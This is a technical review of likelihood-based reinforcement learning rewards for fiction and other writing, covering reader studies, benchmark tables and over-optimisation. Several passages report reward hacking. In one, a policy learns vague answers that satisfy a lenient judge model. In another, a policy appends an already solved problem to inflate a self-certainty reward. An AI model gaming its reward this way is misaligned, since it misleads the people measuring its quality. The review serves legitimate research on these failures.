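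The plot scores in the VR-CLI study are noisy because the samples are small. Readers preferred the untrained planner to the base model 13 to 5, and the trained planner to the untrained one 10 to 6. Odds multiply in a Bradley-Terry model, so the trained planner should beat the base model with odds of $2.6 \times 1.67 \approx 4.3$, or 81% of the time, but it won only 9 of 17 comparisons.

Readers also disagreed with each other. Gurung and Lapata had three annotators judge the same 20 pairs of chapters from the base model and the untrained planner. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. Kappa was 0.21 for overall preference, 0.22 for creativity, 0.10 for characters and 0.06 for language. They call this fair agreement and note that they expected these two systems to be especially hard to tell apart. Still, the trained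 planner's 12–3 lead on language deserves little weight if readers barely agree about language.

### Genres and the smaller model

The result against the base model depends heavily on one book. The trained planner won all five comparisons for the only science fiction novel in the test set, James S. A. Corey's *The Mercy of Gods*. On the other three novels, it won eight, lost four and tied three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

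Gurung and Lapata say that the effect is stronger in science fiction and fantasy. But with the larger model, the trained planner and the base model each won four of the fantasy comparisons, and the other two were ties. In historical fiction, the trained planner won six and lost two. Each genre's sample has five or ten chapters, and the samples overlap because some books count towards more than one genre.

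The 3-billion-parameter model showed a smaller benefit. Its trained planner beat the base model 9 to 8 overall and the untrained planner 10 to 6, but lost to the untrained planner on creativity (5 to 8) and language (6 to 8). The researchers suggest that larger models learn more useful reasoning, which is plausible, but the difference between 13 wins out of 17 and 9 out of 17 could also be chance.

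Readers' preferences did not always match the change in likelihood. The untrained 3-billion-parameter planner made the published chapters harder to predict in every genre, yet readers preferred its chapters to the base model's 12 to 8. In historical fiction, the larger untrained planner worsened perplexity by 0.33% on average, yet readers preferred its chapters 7 to 2. These samples are tiny too, but they suggest that a plan can help a model write a better chapter without making the published one more likely.

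### The correlation between reward and preference

The most direct test of VR-CLI's key assumption uses 60 judgements from the comparisons among the base model, the untrained planner and the trained planner. Gurung and Lapata scored each judgement 0 if the reader preferred the base model's chapter, 1 for a tie and 2 if the reader preferred the chapter written with a plan. When both chapters had plans, a preference for the trained planner's chapter presumably scored 2 and a preference for the other scored 0. They compared these scores with how much the plan improved the perplexity of the published chapter.

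Spearman's rank correlation between likelihood improvement and reader preference was 0.33 ($p = 0.01$), where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The approximate 95% interval is 0.08 to 0.54, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because the 60 judgements cover only four novels. The reward therefore seems to contain some information about what readers prefer, but not much. The squared correlation is 0.11, so the ranking by likelihood improvement accounts for about 11% of the variation in the preference ranks.

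If a plan's improvement and the quality of the resulting chapter followed a joint normal distribution with the same rank correlation, then of two plans, the one with the higher improvement would lead to the better chapter about 61% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 plans would give a chapter about 0.6 standard deviations better than average, compared with 1.77 if the score tracked quality perfectly. Noise in the readers' judgements lowers the measured correlation, so the correlation with underlying quality may be somewhat higher.

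The reward could be useful for comparing planners without paying readers, as Gurung and Lapata suggest. It cannot help anyone choose a plan for an unwritten chapter, because calculating it requires the published text.

The correlation is weaker support for using the reward in training, because it pools judgements across novels and systems, whereas GRPO compares only plans for the same chapter. Science fiction had both the largest likelihood improvements and the clearest preference for the trained planner. A difference like this between books can produce a correlation even if the reward does not distinguish good plans from bad ones within a chapter. Pooling can also hide a real relationship. A better test would have readers rank chapters written from several plans for the same scene.

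Training also makes high-scoring features more common, whatever their quality. A correlation of 0.33 is weak enough that many poor plans can still score highly, like the repetitive one for *Witchcraft for Wayward Girls*.

### A second reader study

Gurung and colleagues repeated the human evaluation in their follow-up work, which used the contrastive version of the reward. They mainly aimed to make reasoning more efficient, using a method called LiteReason in which the model replaces some of its written reasoning with internal vectors. Its output averaged 193 tokens, compared with 721 for an ordinary trained planner.

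The study compared five planners, with 20 comparisons for each of the ten pairs. The average contrastive improvement was 0.67% for the ordinary trained planner, 0.48% for LiteReason, and between 0.05% and 0.12% for the untrained planner and two other methods of internal reasoning. Readers' preferences largely followed the same order, with the ordinary trained planner first, LiteReason second, and the other three clearly behind.

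This is better evidence that the training helps than the original 11–6 result, because each planner took part in 80 comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model combined all of them. But it is not an independent replication, since the same research group used the same novels and the same chapter-writing model. Agreement on the average scores of five planners also doesn't show that the reward can pick the best of several plans for one chapter.

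Other teams have adopted the idea without repeating the experiment. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* groups VR-CLI and *NOVER* together as perplexity rewards, but *NOVER* tests a different kind of story than VR-CLI. The DRO study found that an average log-probability reward brought no improvement on paragraph revision, a task very different from writing fiction.

### Social stories and rubrics

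The creative-writing test in *NOVER* uses SS-GEN, a collection of about 5,000 social stories. These are short texts that explain everyday social situations to autistic children, and they follow strict rules about structure, tone and point of view. The researchers trained on 4,070 of them and tested on 508. Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the results, which are averages over three runs:

| Qwen 2.5 model | 3 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
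|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18.70 | 24.21 |
| Base model prompted to reason | 14.76 | 33.46 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 20.08 | 37.85 |
| Likelihood reward with reference stories | 41.64 | 50.79 |
| Likelihood reward with rubrics | not reported | 64.37 |
| Off-the-shelf Instruct version | 21.25 | 67.72 |

When trained on the same 4,070 stories, models of both sizes did much better with the likelihood reward than with supervised fine-tuning. At 7 billion parameters, however, the model trained with the likelihood reward scored 17 points below Qwen's own Instruct version, which already had extensive general training in following instructions. A developer who only wanted good social stories from a model of this size would have done better with the Instruct version.

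The researchers then replaced the reference stories with rubrics. The model wrote a story followed by an assessment of it, and the reward measured how much the story raised the likelihood of the rubric text. This raised the larger model's score from 50.79% to 64.37%, still slightly below the Instruct version's.

The gain from the rubric version suggests that a published story may be a poor target when the aim is to satisfy a set of rules. But the rubric version changed both the target and the text being rewarded. The standard method rewards the reasoning before the answer, while the rubric version puts the story in place of the reasoning and so rewards the story itself. Either change could explain the gain.

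Human annotators also compared 100 examples and preferred the rubric-trained model's stories on all six criteria. Because the annotators worked from the same kind of rubric, this shows that the stories followed the rules better, but not whether they were more enjoyable or more useful to children.

### OPERA's writing benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues tested OPERA, which combines a likelihood ranking with a reward for useful reflections, on a wider range of writing tasks. Language models judged the writing at the start, after fine-tuning on synthetic reasoning traces and after reinforcement learning:

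| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: start | Fine-tuned | With OPERA | Qwen3 8B: start | Fine-tuned | With OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignBench writing | 5.15 | 5.89 | 6.15 | 6.64 | 7.00 | 7.13 |
| HelloBench completion | 6.59 | 29.68 | 30.08 | 35.77 | 38.70 | 38.91 |
| HelloBench generation | −26.07 | 37.53 | 49.83 | 37.12 | 41.96 | 49.79 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 37.79 | 63.21 | 67.09 | 65.25 | 71.92 | 72.89 |
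| WritingBench | 49.58 | 71.30 | 72.12 | 75.08 | 76.63 | 78.19 |

In the headline result, OPERA raised Llama's average score, which includes a mathematics test, by 125%, from 20.91 to 47.01. Fine-tuning alone had already raised the average to 44.30, accounting for about 90% of the gain. The average also combines incompatible scales. AlignBench scores go up to 10, while HelloBench scores are rescaled so that every difference is four times as large. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen's HelloBench generation score by 7.83 points, which is less than two points on the original percentage scale.

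Most of the gains from reinforcement learning are also small compared with the reported variation. On HelloBench generation, the standard deviations for the two Qwen models are about 10 and 11 points. Only Qwen's gain of 1.56 on WritingBench is more than twice the standard deviation, which is about 0.6.

The ablations cast doubt on whether the likelihood reward produced even that gain. All but the last row start from the fine-tuned Qwen model:

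| Reinforcement learning | HelloBench completion | HelloBench generation | Creative Writing V3 | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.70 | 41.96 | 71.92 | 76.63 |
| Full method | 38.91 | 49.79 | 72.89 | 78.19 |
| Likelihood ranking without reflection reward | 38.92 | 41.63 | 71.29 | 77.15 |
| Reflection reward without likelihood ranking | 33.69 | 46.60 | 68.56 | 77.01 |
| Mathematics problems only | 36.04 | 42.47 | 69.69 | 77.91 |
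| Writing prompts only | 38.45 | 42.50 | 72.54 | 78.03 |
| Rubric scores as the reward | 32.52 | 45.06 | 71.47 | 76.40 |
| Full method without fine-tuning first | 35.35 | 36.10 | 67.20 | 76.08 |

When OPERA's likelihood ranking, the part of its method most similar to VR-CLI, was the only reward for writing, scores stayed almost the same as after fine-tuning. Training on mathematics alone, where the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, produced 1.28 of the 1.56 points gained on WritingBench but lowered the Creative Writing V3 score. General reinforcement learning therefore does not explain all the results, but the case for the likelihood reward itself is weak.

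The full method beat rubric scores on all four benchmarks. The rubric was a generic prompt about constraints, structure, vocabulary and use of context, so the result doesn't show that the method would beat rubrics written for each task.

Jiang and colleagues also tried OPERA on a model with 32 billion parameters. Its score rose from 73.09 to 76.20 on Creative Writing V3 but fell from 79.31 to 78.95 on WritingBench. They suggest the training data limited the model, because a model of the same size had written the synthetic traces.

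### How much weight the judges can bear

OPERA's reward appears to agree much better with a judge than VR-CLI's does with readers. Jiang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 50 writing prompts and compared the likelihood ranking with GPT-4o's scores. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.58, and the mean Kendall correlation, which is based on how often two rankings put a pair in the same order, was 0.54. This test is closer to GRPO than VR-CLI's pooled test is, because GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt.

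But GPT-4o is not a group of readers, and the paper's description of the reward as aligned with human preferences goes beyond this evidence. A Kendall correlation of 0.54 means that the two rankings agree on about 77% of pairs. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with screenwriters on 62% of story pairs. If GPT-4o did equally well and the two sources of error were independent, the likelihood ranking would agree with the screenwriters on

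$$0.77 \times 0.62 + 0.23 \times 0.38 \approx 0.56$$

or 56% of pairs. This is only a rough illustration, because the texts were different and the errors may not be independent. It shows how a strong correlation with a judge can correspond to a weak one with people.

OPERA also uses a judge to select the writing prompts for reinforcement learning, although Jiang and colleagues argue against judge-based rewards because of their biases. They kept prompts on which the model's answer scored 2 or 3 out of 5. In the final evaluation, the benchmarks used GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 as judges. Using several judges reduces the effect of any one model's biases, but the judges may share preferences that readers do not.

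An experiment in *NOVER* shows how much a judge's instructions can matter. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same model that scored the social stories, to provide the training reward for general questions. With lenient instructions, the policy learned to give vague answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy fell from 20.7% to 3.8% under the stricter evaluation. The social-story model never trained against the judge, so it had no comparable chance to learn the judge's weaknesses. But its score of 50.79% still depends on one judge and one set of instructions, and the researchers did not ask people to compare its stories with those of the fine-tuned or Instruct models.

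## Over-optimisation and drift towards the reference text

In Gurung and Lapata's study, readers compared chapters from the start of training with chapters from the checkpoint that had the best validation score. Two checkpoints aren't enough to tell whether quality was still rising at the second or had already begun to fall. Suppose readers would prefer the trained planner to the untrained one 60% of the time after 100 steps, 70% after 200 and 64% after 300. Testing only the last checkpoint would make training look successful, even though the final 100 steps made the chapters worse.

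An over-optimisation curve plots the proxy reward and an independent measure of quality, such as readers' preferences, against the amount of training. Usually both lines rise at first, and over-optimisation begins where the quality line stops rising with the reward.

### The curve for learned rewards

The best-known curves of this kind come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models trained on preferences. Because human judgements were too expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the large one, which they call the gold reward model.

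They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. With reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to its starting value at $e$ times that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the curve looks like this:

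| KL divergence | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.0 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |

The proxy score kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to $d$. Larger reward models and more preference data improved gold scores. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline by itself. If the proxy equals true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both are normally distributed, expected quality rises in a straight line with the proxy score, with slope

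$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality levelled off while the proxy score kept rising, training would improve the text less than the score indicated, without doing harm. If quality fell, the optimiser would have reached outputs where a higher proxy score goes with lower quality. The correlation of 0.33 between VR-CLI's reward and readers' preferences is compatible with either outcome, because it was measured on one small sample of plans and is weak evidence about the plans that longer training would produce.

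Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The same formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### The missing curve for reference likelihood

None of the main studies of likelihood rewards on long text, including those of VR-CLI, JEPO, DRO, NOVER and OPERA, plots such a curve. Xu and colleagues come closest. Without DRO's safeguards, training on average token probability reached its best win rate after 288 steps on ParaRev and after 256 on the medical questions. Performance later collapsed. The step counts show roughly when performance peaked, but the paper does not plot the decline.

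Cost is one obstacle. Researchers would need about 1,470 untied comparisons per checkpoint to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 65% preference at one checkpoint from a 60% preference at the next. At half an hour per comparison, as in Gurung and Lapata's study, that is more than 700 hours of reading per checkpoint. Judge models are far cheaper, but their biases would affect the curve.

### Certainty rewards without a reference

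The nearest evidence comes from rewards for a model's confidence in its own output. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor, which needs neither a reference answer nor a checker. Its reward is self-certainty, which measures how far the model's next-token predictions are from a uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary. For an output $o$ in response to a question $q$,

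$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

A model that assigns every token the same probability scores zero. Training with this reward raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with the correct answers instead raised it to 63.6%.

Whether training stayed stable depended on which model measured the certainty. When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy began exploiting the measure around the 100th update by adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the average certainty. Responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. When the current policy scored its own responses, training stayed stable.

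Self-certainty seems to work less well as a reward when training is longer. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested it on Qwen and Llama models in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, and performance collapsed in every setting. They also tried majority voting, which rewards a response for agreeing with the policy's most common answer. This helped only models with specialised mathematical pretraining. A general 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Training length may explain why the two studies disagree about self-certainty, though their models and data also differed.

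A fixed reference removes some of these exploits. The policy cannot edit a published chapter, so it cannot raise its reward by adding an easy problem to the scored text or making it more repetitive. It also earns nothing for agreement among its own outputs, and the same plan for every prompt will rarely suit a wide range of chapters.

The reference does not make the scoring model harder to exploit, however. The policy still chooses the text that goes in front of the chapter, and a lucky phrase or flawed reasoning there can inflate the chapter's likelihood. VR-CLI's frozen scoring model will respond to such a phrase in the same way throughout training, so Intuitor's result is a warning for VR-CLI, although the exploit itself would not carry over. A fixed reference plausibly slows over-optimisation, but neither study tests this.

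### Two good chapters, one of them published

A fixed reference also creates a problem that certainty rewards do not have. Suppose a woman in a novel learns that her brother has secretly sold the family house. In one version of the chapter (A), she confronts him at dinner. In another (B), she says nothing and spends the night moving her belongings out. Readers would like the two equally, and the author happened to publish A.

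The policy writes three plans. Plan P leads to the quarrel, plan Q leads to the silent departure, and plan R merely says that tension in the family grows. The baseline perplexity of each chapter is 20.0:

| Plan | Readers' rating of the resulting chapter | Perplexity of A | Reward if A is the reference | Perplexity of B | Reward if B is the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: quarrel | 8 out of 10 | 19.5 | 1 | 20.3 | 0 |
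| Q: departure | 8 out of 10 | 20.3 | 0 | 19.5 | 1 |
| R: vague | 5 out of 10 | 19.9 | 0.5 | 19.9 | 0.5 |

With A as the reference, GRPO gives P an advantage of 1.22, R 0 and Q −1.22. Training therefore lowers the probability of Q the most, although Q would produce a better chapter than R. Q's reward is also no higher than a nonsensical plan would receive.

One misleading reference does little damage if the rewards from other novels counteract it. Rahman and colleagues found that training can still work when many rewards are misleading. When they replaced up to 30% of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, test performance barely changed in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% of the answers wrong, while other combinations of model and subject deteriorated at 50%. Each question had one right answer, so the percentages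 do not transfer to fiction.

VR-CLI also avoids the crudest version of the problem, because the policy receives a synopsis of the real chapter, which would already mention the quarrel. The synopsis would leave open how the quarrel starts, what each character notices and who leaves the table first, and there are many good ways to fill in such details.

### The pull of the typical

The errors stop cancelling when authors tend to make the same choice. Let $p^*(y \mid x)$ be the distribution of chapters that published authors write in situations like $x$. If $q$ is the scoring model, the average log-likelihood after plan $z$ is

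$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p^*}\left[\log q(y \mid x,z)\right] = -H(p^*) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x,z)\big)$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ does not depend on the plan, so the best plan is the one that brings the scoring model's predictions closest to what authors usually do. The reward reflects quality only to the extent that authors and publishers had already selected for it when they wrote and accepted these chapters.

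Reinforcement learning can exaggerate the pattern. Suppose that in 100 novels with a similar family betrayal, 70 authors write a confrontation, 20 write a departure and 10 do something stranger. If the reward is 1 for matching the published choice and 0 otherwise, the three kinds of plan average 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A policy that cannot tell the novels apart in advance gets the highest average reward by planning a confrontation every time. Its plans would vary less than the novels it learned from.

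The same pressure applies to style, because small gains on ordinary words add up. A plan that correctly specifies "short sentences, dry humour" might raise the log-probability of each token by 0.01, adding 25 nats over a 2,500-token chapter. A plan that includes an important discovery from the chapter might raise the probability of ten crucial words from 0.01 to 0.1 each, adding 23 nats. In VR-CLI, the previous chapter already shows the author's style, so a stylistic hint should add less. It could matter more where the prompt contains no sample of the expert's writing.

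This reward is poorly suited to encouraging originality. The policy is rewarded for a surprising turn only if the published author took the same turn and the policy could anticipate it, and a turn it can anticipate is not very surprising. Still, the effect may not appear early in training. In the small VR-CLI study, readers preferred the trained planner's chapters for creativity, even though its reasoning borrowed more of its wording from the story notes.

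### How much depends on the reference

Xu and colleagues checked whether DRO makes a model copy the reference wording. They used ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts by the longest sequence of words they share in the same order, with gaps allowed. For comparison, they trained another model with this overlap as its reward:

| Model | ParaRev (%) | RaR-Medicine (%) | ContractNLI (%) |
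|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.4 | 18.5 | 38.1 |
| Full DRO | 61.7 | 22.1 | 46.2 |
| Trained on word overlap | 77.2 | 26.9 | 76.4 |

DRO's outputs moved towards the references. On ParaRev, the shift was about a quarter of that produced by rewarding overlap directly, and on the medical questions it was more than two-fifths. Some of this shift is desirable, since a better revision will often share more words with an expert's.

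The win rates cannot show whether any of the drift towards the reference was harmful. On ParaRev, the judge reads the expert's revision and chooses the candidate that better reflects the expert's changes, so a good revision that solves the problem another way may lose. This suits a task where the expert has responded to particular reviewers, but it means that quality is judged partly by resemblance to the reference.

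Xu and colleagues also replaced the human references with model-written ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote four answers to each query, and the evaluator used for the win rates picked the best. They then trained DRO again and compared the results with the untrained model:

| Answers compared with the untrained model's | ParaRev win rate (%) | RaR-Medicine win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's own reference answers | 58.9 | 56.5 |
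| DRO trained on Claude's references | 57.4 | 55.1 |
| DRO trained on human references | 63.7 | 57.6 |

Training still helped, but the trained model's lead over the untrained one shrank by almost half on ParaRev and by a third on the medical questions. The trained model also ended up slightly below the references it had learned from. On ParaRev, part of the loss may come from the judge, which compared every answer with the human revision. This put a model that had learned Claude's way of revising at a disadvantage even where its edits were equally good.

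### Uninformative references and unfamiliar answers

Many references are of little use for teaching a policy to reason, and training on them can do harm. Xu and colleagues report that DRO collapsed when trained on unfiltered datasets and learned more from a few hundred well-chosen queries.

Their filter removes queries on which GRPO would mostly magnify noise. It uses the starting model to score each query once. It measures how much each reference token's probability varies across reasoning traces, then averages this over the most variable 10% of tokens, which is about 26 tokens in a typical ParaRev reference. They keep roughly the top tenth of queries by score, plus some hard ones. This left 16% of the queries for RaR-Medicine, 12.5% for FinQA, and 200 of the 330 legal contracts.

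Without the filter, DRO with rubric gates still won 61.6% of comparisons on ParaRev. The reported checkpoint had the best validation reward, so it may come from before the collapse.

In *NOVER*, the difficulty was that the policy could not reach the reference behaviour at all. The researchers trained it on FANToM, a set of questions about conversations between several people. Some have false premises, such as a question about what a character thinks of a film when that character was absent from the discussion. The correct response is to decline to answer. These are the accuracies:

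| Method | 3 billion parameters (%) | 7 billion parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.43 | 14.59 |
| Base model prompted to reason | 14.23 | 19.28 |
| *NOVER* | 18.74 | 23.42 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 26.49 | 29.73 |

According to the paper, fine-tuning did better because it trained the model directly on the refusals. A likelihood reward can only reinforce traces that the policy writes, and the starting model rarely questioned a premise. If one trace in 1,000 did so, only 0.8% of groups of eight would include such a trace.

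In fiction, drift towards the references will therefore be uneven. A policy can easily learn to write more of the typical plans it already produces, but it may learn almost nothing from an unusual chapter.

### Held-out books, early stopping and KL penalties

Testing on new books, as Gurung and Lapata did, guards against memorisation, but not against over-optimisation if the test uses the same reward. Having readers judge the chapters that several checkpoints generate for held-out books, preferably including some from genres absent from training, would be more informative.

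Early stopping has a similar weakness. *NOVER* usually stops training when the validation reward, particularly the part for correct formatting, no longer improves. This saves computation but can miss over-optimisation, during which the validation reward is still improving. Rahman and colleagues suggest watching for saturation, the point where the training reward first reaches 99% of its maximum. In one experiment with only eight training problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 32.1 percentage points on MATH500 before saturation and at most 0.9 afterwards. That is a good reason not to train much past saturation when the reward depends on correct answers, as it did there, but a policy exploiting a likelihood reward could lose quality well before its reward levels off.

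KL penalties may offer little beyond early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not improve its outputs at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. VR-CLI's penalty is so weak that it probably does little to limit how far the policy moves.

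How far a policy can safely move depends on how much the reward has to go on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit for rewards learned from $M$ preference comparisons. With a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}$$

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million doubles $\log M$, so the useful budget doubles but the achievable gain rises by only 41%. The formula closely fitted their experiments, in which a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences. It does not provide a budget for VR-CLI, because a thousand published chapters contain no comparisons between better and worse chapters.

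### Several references for each prompt

The most direct answer to the single-reference problem is to use more references. Xu and colleagues suggest averaging R3 over a set of them. In the two-chapter example, however, averaging would give all three plans a reward of 0.5, so the vague plan, R, would tie with the two good ones, P and Q. Taking each plan's best score instead would give 1 to P and Q and 0.5 to R, which is the order readers would choose.

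A novel has only one published version of each chapter, so someone would have to write any alternative versions. If a language model wrote them, the policy would learn that model's habits as well.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, use three references per prompt in a method called RLVRR, which scores the written answer itself instead of a likelihood. A language model picks out the key points of each reference and a few keywords for each point. For every key point, the reward compares the sequence of keywords in the answer with the sequence in the reference:

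$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the longer sequence}}$$

The method takes the best match among the three references and averages over the key points. An answer with all four keywords in the right order scores 1. One that repeats the whole list four times scores 4/16, or 0.25. When the reward instead depended only on whether the keywords appeared, the model wrote bloated answers to cover them, and its average score on five instruction-following benchmarks fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The other half of the reward checks style, including length and formatting, with small programs based on the references.

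Using one reference instead of three lowered the average only from 31.1 to 30.7. That is encouraging, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses in the training data, and three answers from one model probably differ much less than chapters by three novelists.

RLVRR also beat RLPR's likelihood reward, which averaged 27.5 with the same 3-billion-parameter model. RLVRR relied less on memorisation than fine-tuning did. The similarity in meaning between its answers and the references fell from 0.84 on training prompts to 0.78 on new ones, while for fine-tuning it fell from 0.85 to 0.76. Five RLVRR answers to the same prompt were about as varied as five from Qwen's own Instruct model. That test would not detect answers to different prompts becoming more alike, or a general drift towards GPT-4o-mini's style.

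For fiction, keywords could make the single-reference problem worse. If the published chapter contains a quarrel at dinner, its keywords might include the table, the accusation and the brother's reply. A chapter in which the sister silently packs her things would contain few of these keywords, however well written.
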